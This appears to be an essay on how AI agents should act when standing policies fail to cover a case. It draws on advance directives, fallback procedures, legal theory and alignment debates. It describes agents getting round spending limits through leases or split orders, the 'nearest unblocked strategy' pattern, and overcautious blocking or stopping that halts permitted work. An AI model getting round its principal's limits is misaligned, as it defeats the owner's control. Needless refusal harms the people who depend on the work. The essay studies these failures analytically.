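The argument depends on two kinds of interests. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a painting class. Critical interests concern what makes a life good as a whole, such as raising children well or staying independent. Dworkin held that Margo still has the critical interests she formed earlier, even though she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. If she thought that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, keeping her alive harms her even though she enjoys each day. Dworkin also argued that the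 right to decide belongs to Margo as she was when competent, because her present wishes no longer express a settled view of how to live.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that healthy people often know little about what dementia is like and may imagine misery in patients who are content. A competent person who learns more can change a directive, but Margo can't. Dresser also doubted that everyone cares about their life as a whole, since many people take each day as it comes. Some philosophers would add that Margo may have so little psychological connection to the woman who signed the directive that it is unclear why that woman should decide for her. Dresser concluded that doctors should give priority to the patient in front of them and treat the pneumonia.

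Dresser's point about ignorance is the easier one to address in a directive. Someone who has cared for a parent with dementia, and who writes that they refuse treatment even if they seem happy, has foreseen Margo's situation. But this doesn't settle whether they may choose for the person they will become. Dworkin has a good case for following such a directive if Margo's past values still count among her interests. But if only what she can now care about counts, even a perfectly informed directive gives doctors no reason to let her die.

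A German survey suggests that clearer wording in an advance directive would persuade some of the people who object to following it, but not most. *Flaws in advance directives that request withdrawing assisted feeding in late-stage dementia* reports that 25% of respondents would not follow a directive refusing treatment for pneumonia in late-stage dementia. That share fell by about a third, to 16.3%, when the directive also asked them to withhold antibiotics even if the patient appeared content. The remaining objectors presumably understood the patient's request but thought it wrong to carry out.

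### Predicting preferences by computer

Because relatives and documents both fall short, some bioethicists propose using a computer to predict what the patient would want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007), Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, who had earlier reviewed surrogates' accuracy, made an early case for using statistics about what similar patients want. Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea in 2014 as the "patient preference predictor". Researchers would survey many people about which treatments they would want in various conditions, and record facts such as age, sex and religion. A statistical model would then estimate how likely a particular patient was to want a treatment, and the surrogate could use that estimate in deciding.

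Such a model would predict poorly for someone whose wishes are unusual for their age and background. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp et al., 2024) instead proposes training a language model to answer as the individual patient would. With the patient's prior consent, it could be trained on their emails, social media posts, medical records and earlier treatment decisions.

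Testing either kind of predictor is difficult because nobody can ask an incapacitated patient whether the answer was right. Researchers can compare predictions with the answers of people who can still decide, but those people are mostly imagining an illness they don't have, and many will change their minds. A model trained on someone's emails may also learn a lot about how they write but very little about whether they would accept a ventilator. It could then give a typical person's answer in the patient's style, which a grieving family might find hard to question.

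Other objections would apply even to an accurate predictor. Nathaniel Sharadin argued in 2018 that facts about what similar people want are the wrong kind of evidence for a decision about one person, much as a court shouldn't convict someone only because most people in a crowd were guilty. A model trained on the patient's own writing partly avoids this objection. Jakob Mainz has argued that some patients may not want an algorithm to influence the decision, even if it predicts their treatment preferences correctly. Patients could state in their directives whether anyone may use a predictor and whether its answer should outweigh their family's.

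## What the agent does when no rule fits

A patient who names a proxy has decided who takes over when the living will doesn't cover a decision. The small firm's owner hasn't named anyone, so when the printer breaks during the flight, the agent is required to ask but nobody can answer. A usable fallback specifies what triggers it, what the agent should do, and who hears about it afterwards.

### How the agent notices a gap

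The simplest trigger for a fallback is a list of permitted actions. Default denial blocks anything not on the list, so the agent doesn't have to judge what is unusual. Such a closing rule determines whether each action is allowed, and some legal philosophers conclude that it leaves no gaps. A timer is almost as simple, starting the fallback if the owner hasn't replied within thirty minutes.

Lists and timers work even if the agent understands nothing about the situation, but they detect only what somebody chose to check. The overpriced $480 toner is on the list and under the limit, so no check flags it, and the agent has to notice that the price is odd.

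Once the agent has noticed, it could do several things:

| Fallback | The firm's version | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Don't buy the printer | A missed purchase costs little | The work never gets done |
| Wait for an answer | Hold the order until the owner lands | The answer will come in time | The price or the need changes |
| Return to a safe state | Cancel unfinished orders and pause | Somebody has checked that the state is safe | Conditions have made it unsafe |
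| Carry on with the last instruction | Keep placing the usual orders | Stopping is dangerous, or others rely on the routine | The instruction is out of date |
| Pass the decision on | Ask the bookkeeper | The deputy has the authority and the facts | The deputy approves without understanding |

Refusing and waiting look the same to someone who needs to print, but waiting keeps the request open. Waiting needs a time limit, or the agent may wait forever. If the agent passes decisions to deputies, the owner should name them and set their order in advance. Otherwise the agent could learn to ask whoever usually agrees.

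### Lost links and safe mode

A pilot whose radio fails in cloud can't stop and wait, so US aviation rules require the pilot to continue along the route in the last clearance. The pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the one last assigned, the one the controller said to expect, and the minimum for that stretch. A pilot who reaches clear weather must stay in it and land as soon as practicable. Controllers know these rules and can keep other aircraft out of the way, so predictability matters more than finding the best route.

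Drones have a similar procedure for a lost link, when the pilot can no longer control the aircraft by radio. The drone flies a maneuver its operator planned beforehand, and larger drones can broadcast the code 7400 to alert air traffic controllers. Many consumer drones climb to a preset height and return to where they took off, unless the owner has set them to hover or land instead. The right setting depends on the place, since returning to the takeoff point is a bad idea if the drone took off from a boat that has since moved, as is landing immediately over a lake.

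The fallback can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy helicopter drone lost its link over Maryland and should have turned back. Because of a software fault, it instead flew 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control. Fallbacks run so rarely that people may not notice a fault until they need the fallback. The firm's owner could test the fallback by leaving the agent's questions unanswered for an afternoon.

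When no rule fits, a spacecraft enters safe mode. It stops its scientific work, keeps its power and temperature stable, and waits for instructions from Earth. NASA's New Horizons did this on July 4, 2015, ten days before its closest approach to Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way. Engineers had the spacecraft back at work by July 7, but the mission lost about thirty planned observations.

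During the flyby itself, waiting for instructions from Earth could have wasted a journey of more than nine years, so the team had programmed a different fallback for those days. If something went wrong, the spacecraft would fix what it could and rejoin its schedule on its own. The owner of a purchasing agent could likewise tell it to wait for approval in most weeks but to replace broken equipment at once in the week before a big delivery.

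### A weapon that must stop or ask

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets a fallback for American weapons that select or attack targets with some autonomy. Such a weapon must complete an attack within time, area and other limits that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing".

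The 2012 version mentioned only time. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of that version, points out that the new wording adds the geographic limit and leaves room for other limits. The new wording also softens the standard of proof, because testing must now "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon behaves this way, rather than "ensure" that it does.

The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. It rules out reaching the lowest possible risk by never attacking. It also requires many new autonomous weapons to be monitored for changes in their surroundings, data or use that could make them fail. The directive doesn't cover cyber weapons, so it sets no fallback for an AI agent that attacks computer networks.

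An autonomous weapon has to detect when it has gone beyond what its commander intended. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm launched at a specific formation of tanks twenty minutes after aerial reconnaissance detected it. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is unclear whether the commander's approval still covers a single tank that seems to have belonged to the formation. A swarm that only matches vehicles to its target description might attack without detecting that the approval may not apply.

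If a weapon stops whenever it can't consult its operator, an enemy can disable it by jamming the radio link. After losing the data link, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could keep pursuing a target that the operator had already selected. This is easier to defend than letting the drone choose a new target, since a person made the original choice, but the operator can no longer call off the attack. Office agents are open to a milder form of jamming. If the purchasing agent stops whenever it receives a confusing message, anyone who knows its email address can keep it from working.

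The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, so the wording of the stop-or-ask clause may change.

### The robotaxi that pulled over

On October 2, 2023, a car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then began its programmed maneuver for pulling over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

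Cruise had expected its cars to be in collisions and had programmed them to respond by pulling over. That makes sense after a minor collision, because a stationary car blocks traffic, and San Francisco's fire department had complained about robotaxis obstructing it. But Fortune (2024) reports that the software had classified this crash as a side impact. The engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash for a review Cruise had commissioned. Exponent found that the car had failed to detect where the woman was and had misjudged both the point of impact and its own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

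The car therefore applied a rule that seemed to fit. A further instruction for unforeseen situations wouldn't have helped, because the car had no indication that it was in one. A rule with a simpler trigger might have helped, such as staying put after any collision unless the car can account for everyone nearby, though that would have blocked a lane for a while. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how their software responded to such crashes.

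According to Cruise, its staff played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging in meetings with officials the next day but didn't mention the dragging aloud. The review, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead. Smith (2024) notes that both Cruise and GM are clients of the firm and that its report doesn't discuss GM's internal deliberations. Because staff relied on the video, officials could miss the most important fact about the accident. An agent that has used its fallback should say so in the first line of its message to the owner, not just record it in a log.

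### Stop-loss orders in the flash crash

A stop-loss order is a standing instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a chosen level. An investor who owns a share worth $40 might set the level at $36. When the price reaches $36, the usual kind of stop-loss order becomes an order to sell at the best price available. The investor probably expects to get about $36, but the instruction sets no minimum.

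On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission reported more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of moments before. Some shares sold for a penny. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, later said that more than $2 billion of individual investors' stop-loss orders were triggered in that half hour.

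Other fallbacks helped to cause those prices. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause after an extreme price movement so staff could work out what was happening. The pauses were prudent for each firm, but they removed many buyers at once. Orders to sell at any price then reached placeholder bids of a penny, which firms had posted without ever expecting to use them.

Exchanges canceled the trades that were at least 60% away from the earlier price. An investor who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while one who had sold it for $17 did not. A stop-limit order, which also sets a minimum price, would have protected both. But an investor who uses one is left holding the share if the price falls past the minimum and never recovers.

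One automatic pause helped that day. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in an important stock-index future for five seconds, and its price then steadied and began to recover. This pause stopped both buying and selling, whereas the firms' own pauses removed buyers while selling continued. A company with many AI agents should therefore check what happens if they all use their fallbacks at once. If every purchasing agent pauses but the sales agents keep taking orders, the company may promise goods it can't supply.

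### The price of stopping, guessing and waiting

A cautious fallback works only if the agent detects that it is outside its policy and can refrain from acting without serious consequences. The Cruise car did not meet the first condition, and New Horizons at Pluto did not meet the second.

The broken printer shows how to compare the costs. Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the owner would want the $620 replacement. If the owner wants it, each hour without a printer costs the firm $5. The owner will be on a plane for ten hours, and answering the agent afterward will take $3 worth of the owner's time. If the agent drops the matter without telling anyone, the office will go without a printer for twenty hours. An unwanted printer costs $90 to send back, or the full $620 if the seller doesn't take returns.

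| | Seller takes returns | No returns |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and buy | 0.2 × $90 = $18 | 0.2 × $620 = $124 |
| Wait for the owner | 0.8 × $50 + $3 = $43 | $43 |
| Stop and tell nobody | 0.8 × $100 = $80 | $80 |

The agent should buy the returnable printer and wait before buying the other. Let *q* be the chance that the guess is wrong, *L* the cost of a wrong guess, *D* the cost of the delay if the guess would have been right, and *k* the cost of answering. Guessing costs less on average than waiting when *q* < (*D* + *k*)/(*L* + *D*). The agent therefore needs to be about 62% sure of its guess before buying the returnable printer and 92% sure before buying the other. The owner can estimate *L*, *D* and *k* when writing the policy, but *q* depends on how well the agent knows what the owner wants.

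The comparison also assumes that the agent notices the gap. Suppose waiting is the right choice, as with the printer without returns, and an unnoticed gap costs as much as a guess. An agent that notices 30% of such gaps costs the firm an average of $99.70 per gap, while one that notices 90% costs $51.10. Helping the agent notice more gaps can therefore save more than refining what it does once it notices one.

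### How often an agent can stop

An agent that stops too often defeats the purpose of having a policy. For example, an owner might need two minutes to approve an order in advance, but ten to restart a stopped task because they have to work out what happened. The policy then saves time only if the agent stops on fewer than one order in five, and the real limit is lower because writing the policy also took time.

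The longer the task, the less often an agent can stop and still finish it. Suppose an agent working overnight takes 200 actions, and each has the same independent chance of stopping it until morning. If that chance is 1%, the agent finishes on only 13% of nights. To finish on 90% of nights, the chance must be no more than about 1 in 1,900. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions in Anthropic's tests. If each of those blocks had ended the run, the agent would have stopped early on 55% of nights.

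A block in auto mode stops only the blocked action, and the agent can try a safer route. At launch, after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode stopped the agent and asked the user, or ended the run if it couldn't ask. The purchasing agent could likewise hold the printer order and keep buying paper, so an unanswered question about the printer delays only that order.

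## Whether standing policies bring value inference back

Holding a printer order overnight leaves the firm without a printer for a few hours. Suppose instead that at eight one evening, a manufacturer recalls the battery in the office's backup power unit because it can catch fire. A replacement costs $700, and the purchasing agent's limit is $500 an order. The owner has just boarded a flight and will be unreachable for 12 hours. The agent can switch the unit off remotely, but the policy doesn't mention equipment the firm already owns.

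Cases like this support an argument that a standing policy only postpones value inference:

1. A policy is finite. It contains only the clauses that the principal thought of and had time to write.
2. A capable agent with enough work will meet situations the principal didn't foresee, and will create others by finding new ways to do its job.
3. The policy doesn't settle what to do in some of these situations.
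4. To settle them well, the agent has to know what the principal values.
5. A policy therefore makes value inference rarer but doesn't make it unnecessary.

A finite policy can cover every case, as "spend no more than $500" does for purchases. But the owner may reject the answer it gives, as with the $620 printer. The argument is stronger if it includes such cases too, as its oldest version does.

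### Aristotle on equity

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* explains in Book 5 why even a well-made law sometimes goes wrong. Laws have to be general, but on some subjects no general statement is always correct, so the lawmaker settles for what is usually right. Aristotle locates the error "in the nature of the thing" rather than in the lawmaker, because practical affairs vary too much.

When the law fails in this way, Aristotle thinks it is right to correct it by adding what the lawmaker would have said if present, and would have put into the law if they had known. He calls this correction equity, and compares it to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit each stone.

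Under Aristotle's test, judges ask what the lawmaker would have said, so the test doesn't encourage them to replace the law with their own opinions. But he also describes equity as a kind of justice, which assumes that the lawmaker was aiming at a just result. A firm's owner may not be aiming at one, and then an agent that asks what the owner would have said may get a different answer from one that asks what is right.

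### The recall under three readings

The agent could read its $500 limit literally, read it in light of its purpose, or combine it with a closing rule that forbids whatever the policy doesn't permit.

| Reading | The $700 replacement | The dangerous battery |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Ask the owner and wait 12 hours | Leave it on, since no clause covers it |
| By purpose | Depends on why the owner set the limit | Switch it off and warn anyone in the building |
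| With a closing rule | Don't buy it | Leave it on, since no clause permits switching it off |

The purpose of the limit is unclear, because a policy a few lines long is compatible with more than one. A necessary replacement is within the spirit of the rule if the owner wanted to prevent waste, but it defeats the rule if the owner wanted to see every large order because the firm is short of cash.

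The decision about the battery itself is easier, because almost any owner would want it off and the staff warned. The agent can infer this while knowing almost nothing about this particular owner. The spending limit has little to do with the urgent part of the problem, since a replacement would arrive the next day at the earliest and wouldn't make the office safer that night. A sensible agent would therefore switch the unit off, warn the staff and leave the $700 decision until the owner lands.

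Small changes to the case make the inference much harder. If the same unit also powered a freezer containing $6,000 of a customer's samples, switching the unit off would remove a small risk of fire but ruin the samples. The agent would need to know how the owner weighs a certain loss against a small risk, and owners differ on that.

After the flight, the owner could add a clause that lets the agent switch off equipment that endangers people, warn those nearby and spend up to $1,000 on a replacement. The clause would be well worth writing, and the agent would no longer have to fill that gap in its instructions. But manufacturers also recall office chairs with weak legs and lamps with loose screws, and the agent would have to decide which of these endanger people.

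### Meaning, wishes and what is good

An agent may have to infer what its instructions mean, what the principal would want in the case at hand, or what is good. Suppose the policy also lets the agent sell used equipment online. That wording covers the recalled battery, and an owner who is short of cash might welcome the $150 from selling it. But selling a fire hazard to a stranger is wrong whatever the owner wants.

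Which of these an agent has to infer depends on the stage of the work:

| Stage | What the words mean | What the principal would want | What is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a policy | How the agent will read each clause | Always, for every case the clause covers | Which actions to rule out for other people's sake |
| Classifying a case | Always | When the words leave the case in doubt | Seldom |
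| Resolving a conflict of rules | Whether the rules really conflict and whether the policy ranks them | When it doesn't rank them | When someone outside the firm bears the cost |
| Filling a gap | Whether there is a gap | Always, unless a closing rule applies | When the principal's wishes would harm others |

An owner who writes a standing policy has to infer their own future wishes, and often gets them wrong. If a model drafts the policy instead, it has to infer the owner's wishes before seeing any cases.

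Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, makes a similar argument about the principles developers give their models. A principle may conflict with another, be too broad to settle a case, or have no bearing on the choice. Someone then has to make a further judgment, and adding more principles doesn't remove that need, because someone still has to apply them. Researchers have measured differences in how models interpret the same principle, which fits this account.

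A well-meaning agent can still lack this knowledge. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* compares an intent-aligned AI to a human assistant who tries hard to do what the operator wants but may still fail to work out what that is. Such an agent could buy the $700 battery against the owner's wishes.

An agent can also know what is good without acting on it. In a comment on *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, a reader argues that no list of forbidden actions can cover all the ways a request might harm other people, so a model has to weigh those harms itself. Seth Herd, who wrote the post, agrees that this requires a good grasp of human values, but he assumes developers will want models to put instructions ahead of their own moral views.

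### A rule that closes every gap

A principal can make a policy cover every action by adding a rule that forbids whatever the policy doesn't permit. The agent then has no reason to wonder what the principal would have said about an unlisted action, because the answer is always no. If this works, the argument fails at its third premise, because the policy already decides every case.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the law's silence never leaves a gap, even if no legislature has adopted a rule for cases the law doesn't address. Navarro (2024), in *Legal Reasons, Normative Determinacy, and Rules of Closure*, reconstructs the argument. For Raz, the law requires an act when it gives a conclusive reason to do it, and permits leaving the act undone exactly when it gives no such reason. A gap would be a case in which the law neither requires an act nor permits leaving it undone. The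 law would then both lack a conclusive reason for the act and have one, which is impossible. So if one person claims a service from another and no law gives them a right to it, the court must reject the claim.

Navarro replies that a definition can't decide a dispute. On one reading, Raz's closing rule amounts to "an action is not prohibited if and only if it is not prohibited", which is true but gives a judge no duty to protect anyone. A closing rule that imposes such a duty has to come from an authority. Article 19 of Argentina's constitution, for example, expressly permits everything the law doesn't prohibit. Criminal law usually has a similar rule against punishing people for acts that no law had made a crime. Other branches of law often lack one. In a dispute between private parties, protecting one party's freedom can mean denying the other compensation.

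The firm's owner can answer Navarro's objection by adopting a closing rule, which is within the owner's authority and takes only a sentence. Until the owner does so, the objection still applies. An agent might accept a free trial because the policy doesn't forbid it, even though the policy doesn't authorize it either.

Raz also limited his claim to cases where the law is silent. He accepted that the law leaves a case open when its words are imprecise or its reasons conflict, and a closing rule resolves neither problem.

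H. L. A. Hart's standard example of imprecise words, from 1958, is a rule against vehicles in a park. The rule clearly applies to cars, but it may or may not apply to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the settled cases the rule's core and the borderline ones its penumbra. Lon Fuller replied the same year that even the core depends on the rule's purpose. A working military truck put on a pedestal in the park as a memorial is certainly a vehicle, but few people would think the rule was meant to keep it out. As Caputo notes, Hart held that courts must balance competing interests when the existing rules don't decide a case.

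Every permission has its own borderline cases. Suppose a supplier offers the replacement battery for $450 plus a $250 deposit, which it refunds when the old battery comes back. The agent has to decide whether this is a $450 order or a $700 order before it can apply the closing rule. The agent therefore still has to classify cases, even though the closing rule means it no longer has to fill gaps. Fuller's truck example suggests that classifying cases well sometimes requires knowing what the rule is for.

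A closing rule also assumes that doing nothing is harmless. Read strictly, a rule that forbids everything unlisted forbids the agent both to switch the battery off and to leave it on, so it makes sense only with an unstated exception for inaction. That exception is safe when the agent is deciding whether to order toner, but not when something dangerous is already running. The robotaxi and stock market cases show that active fallbacks can also do harm, so the owner has to consider the circumstances whichever default they choose.

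For routine purchasing, a closing rule is still the best defense against the argument. Refusals do little harm there, borderline cases are few, and the owner can add permission for a few protective actions, such as switching equipment off and warning people. The owner has to judge in advance which actions are protective, but can do this calmly and with help.

### Rules that shut out deliberation

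One can also accept that rules give some wrong answers and defend following them anyway. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Raz describes a woman who hears late one night about an investment offer that expires at midnight. She declines without concluding that the investment is bad, because she is too tired to trust her judgment. Raz calls her tiredness an exclusionary reason, meaning a reason not to act on her own view of the investment.

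On Raz's account of authoritative rules, the existence of a law with authority is a reason to do what it requires and a reason "for excluding conflicting considerations" (quoted in Bix, 2023). If a $500 limit works this way, the agent doesn't weigh the merits of a $520 offer at all. This is especially useful for AI agents because they read text written by strangers, and text on a seller's page can't persuade an agent to exceed a limit if the agent doesn't consider arguments about it.

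In *Playing by the Rules* (1991), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer accepted that a rule is a generalization, so people who follow it will sometimes apply it where doing so doesn't serve its purpose. They may reasonably prefer these mistakes to the ones they would make by judging each case. Rules also allocate power, since whoever decides when to make an exception has the real authority.

An example shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose the agent considers 100 orders above $500, of which the owner would approve 30. Refusing a good order costs $10 in delay, and placing a bad one costs $90. An agent that always refuses makes 30 mistakes, which cost $300. An agent that uses its judgment, and is right 80% of the time on both good and bad orders, makes only 20 mistakes, but they cost $1,320 because it places 14 bad orders ($1,260) and refuses six good ones ($60). With error rate *e*, judgment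 costs 70*e* × $90 + 30*e* × $10 = $6,600*e*, so it costs less than always refusing only if the agent is right more than about 95.5% of the time.

By the same arithmetic, the defense fails when refusing a good order costs too much. If each such refusal costs $200 instead of $10, always refusing costs $6,000, while judgment that is right 80% of the time costs $2,460. Someone therefore has to know roughly what refusals cost before choosing to exclude judgment, and the owner's estimate for ordinary purchases doesn't apply to the recall.

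An agent that follows an exclusionary rule also has to know which considerations the rule excludes. The $500 limit presumably excludes "this is a bargain", but it probably doesn't exclude "the building may burn down", because the owner had money in mind. The agent can tell which considerations are excluded only by working out why the owner made the rule. Moreso (2024), in *On the Exclusionary Scope of Razian Reasons*, admires Raz's account but doubts parts of it. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, criticizes the idea of exclusionary reasons itself, which he and Raz had formally debated three times in the 1980s.

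The owner can specify the scope directly, for example by writing that no argument about price or convenience justifies exceeding $500 but that a threat to safety is a reason to call the bookkeeper. This keeps most of the protection, because a stranger who invents a threat might get the agent to make the call but couldn't get it to spend the money.

### Inferring intent in a narrow task

Even if some inference remains, it may be far easier than learning a person's values. Christiano's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes. An ambitious learner would know a person's long-term preferences so well that it could keep pursuing their goals after their death. A narrow one would learn what the person is trying to do now, such as schedule an appointment. A purchasing agent needs only the narrow kind, because it can keep the supply cupboard well stocked without knowing the owner's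 long-term preferences.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is generally pessimistic about alignment, grants part of this. In *Task AGI*, a page on Arbital, a now inactive website on mathematics and AI alignment, he contrasts an AI that carries out limited orders with one that pursues long-term goals on its own. He suggests that explaining to an AI what counts as curing cancer safely, though hard, may be easier than describing everything people value. An AI that works on limited tasks can also ask its users questions, provided it recognizes that a situation is ambiguous. He thinks all this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Yudkowsky was thinking of AI powerful enough to change the course of history, so the problem should be much easier for an AI that orders office supplies.

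Herd takes the case for following instructions further in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. The AI learns what people tend to mean by what they say, which is different from learning what they want. Herd compares it to a good employee, who may be certain that their boss deeply wants a vacation but won't arrange one without asking, because the boss would dislike having that decision made for them. If told to set up a European division, the employee presents possible plans before committing the budget to one.

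This is persuasive when the agent's principal is available to answer. When the owner is on a flight, the agent can't do the checking that makes imperfect inference safe. Herd also considers giving an AI a ranked list of standing instructions: shut down if told to, stay open to new instructions, and only then carry out the latest one. In one version, the AI would also shut down if its principal is missing. In the recall case, the agent would therefore shut down an hour into the flight, while the battery was still on.

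*Intent alignment seems incoherent*, a post from October 2025, argues that following intent either turns into learning people's values in full or breaks down somewhere. Any answer to a clarifying question is another instruction with its own ambiguities, so the AI has to judge when to stop asking. It also has to resolve conflicts between instructions and notice when someone asks for something they would regret. Herd agreed about long-term intentions, which he said people mostly don't have, but replied that by following intent he means following a particular instruction as the person intended it.

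The post's author then asked about a rogue programmer who takes over the channel through which the AI receives its instructions. If the AI obeys the programmer, it isn't following its developers' intent, but to ignore the programmer it must have learned that intent in some other way. The objection is fair, but an owner can reduce the problem with ordinary security measures, such as requiring a second person to confirm any change to the policy. For the firm's agent, Herd's argument is stronger as long as the tasks stay small and somebody answers questions.

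### The nearest action that no rule forbids

Even a narrow task can go wrong if the agent searches hard enough for ways to do it. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, another of Yudkowsky's essays, imagines a machine that brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. A user who wants their mother rescued from a burning building, but asks only that she be far from it, may get an explosion that throws her body clear. A neighbor who heard the same request would understand that the user wants her alive. Today's language models would too, but an agent that understands a request can still look for the easiest way to satisfy its wording.

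Adding prohibitions helps less than people expect. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes an AI whose goal is to make people happy and which starts planning to give them heroin. When its programmers forbid that, it turns to cocaine. When they forbid all known drugs, it starts researching a new one. When they forbid it to drug people by force, it plans an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. Each ban removes an option but leaves the goal unchanged, so the AI moves to the most similar option that remains.

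The page lists conditions for this pattern: the AI is searching for whatever serves its goal, the possible actions are too varied for anyone to list, and the designers lack an exact definition of what they want. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet these conditions, because a player told to avoid the center has only eight other squares. Purchasing meets them. If the owner forbids the $700 order, the agent might lease the battery for $45 a month. If the owner forbids leases, it might buy two half-size batteries at $350 each.

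Users often write policies for agents as a task plus some bans. Christiano commented that no sensible designer would build a system that maximizes a stated goal minus a list of exceptions, because the design is hopeless from the start. He is probably right about designers, and current agents don't pursue a single goal as relentlessly as the AI in the story. But an agent that tries a public website after a failed upload to a private drive has followed the same pattern on a small scale.

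Arbital recommends a list of permitted kinds of action instead of an ever longer list of forbidden ones, which supports the closing rule. The alternative, explored in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, is for the AI to generalize from the bans. An agent that did this would see that the owner forbade the lease and the split order for the same reason, and wouldn't look for a third way around the limit, but it would need value inference to work out that reason.

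### A small share of a large number

A policy that settled 99.9% of the situations an agent meets would be excellent, but it would still leave 10 open in every 10,000 actions. The firm's agent places fifty orders a day, so it would meet a gap every 20 working days, or about once a month. A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day would meet ten gaps every day.

This is much better than having no policy. If an agent had to infer the owner's wishes for all million actions and was wrong 5% of the time, it would make 50,000 mistakes. With the policy, it would have to infer them only 1,000 times and would make 50 mistakes, provided that the policy's own answers are right. But the cases the policy doesn't cover are unusual, so the agent will probably be wrong more often in them. If it were wrong 20% of the time, it would make 200 mistakes.

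If each of the 1,000 gaps is a different kind of situation that arises once in a million actions, writing a clause for every one isn't worth the effort. The owner should write clauses only for the few that could do serious damage, and leave the rest to consultation or inference. If the agents notice 90% of their gaps, they still miss 100 of the 1,000 and act without asking anyone.

The 99.9% may be too optimistic, because the owner will have estimated it from past cases, and an agent changes the mix of cases as it finds new suppliers, tools and ways to combine orders. Razeghi points out that tests on a fixed set of examples can miss failures that appear only when a model generates its own behavior, and bounds the difference in failure rates by the total variation distance. This is the most that the share of any group of cases differs between the old mix and the new one. If the distance is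 2%, the share of open cases could rise from 0.1% to as much as 2.1%, or 21,000 in a million.

### When the agent understands more than its principal

A more capable agent finds some of the inference easier. An agent that has studied thousands of the owner's decisions may classify a borderline order more reliably than the bookkeeper, and may notice gaps that a simpler agent misses.

But the policy covers less of what such an agent can do. In Arbital's story, the bans fail because the AI becomes able to think of more options, not because anyone rewrites them. A limit on orders and a ban on contracts cover most of what a simple purchasing program might try, but little of what an agent could try if it understood tax law, corporate structures and commodity markets better than the owner's accountant.

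Consultation becomes less useful at the same time. If the agent proposes to guarantee next year's paper supply through a chain of linked agreements, the owner knows only what the agent has told them about the plan. The owner could stay in control by refusing everything they don't understand, but they would miss out on more as the agent became more capable, because more and more of its best ideas would be beyond their understanding.

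The question of what the owner would want may have no definite answer. The owner has no opinion about options they can't grasp, so the agent has to work out what they would want if they understood. Yudkowsky calls a version of this standard, applied to humanity as a whole, coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. What the owner would want may depend on which facts they learn first and who explains them, and the agent would be the one explaining. The agent can't simply report the owner's wishes, because it has to choose among several ways of forming them, and some idea of what is good for the owner will influence that choice.

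Herd's proposal assumes that AI improves slowly enough for people to ask the right questions and to shut a system down if they dislike the answers. Herd concedes that the approach would be much less workable if progress were very fast. Christiano finds the narrow approach relatively tractable, but he is not sure that anything short of the ambitious one will be enough in the end.

How much this matters to the firm depends on what the owner delegates. The owner can check whether the cupboard is full and what last month's orders cost without understanding how the agent chose its suppliers, so a far more capable agent could order supplies under much the same policy. If they asked it to plan the firm's next ten years, they would have to rely on the agent's account of what they would want, and they couldn't check that account by adding a clause to the policy.
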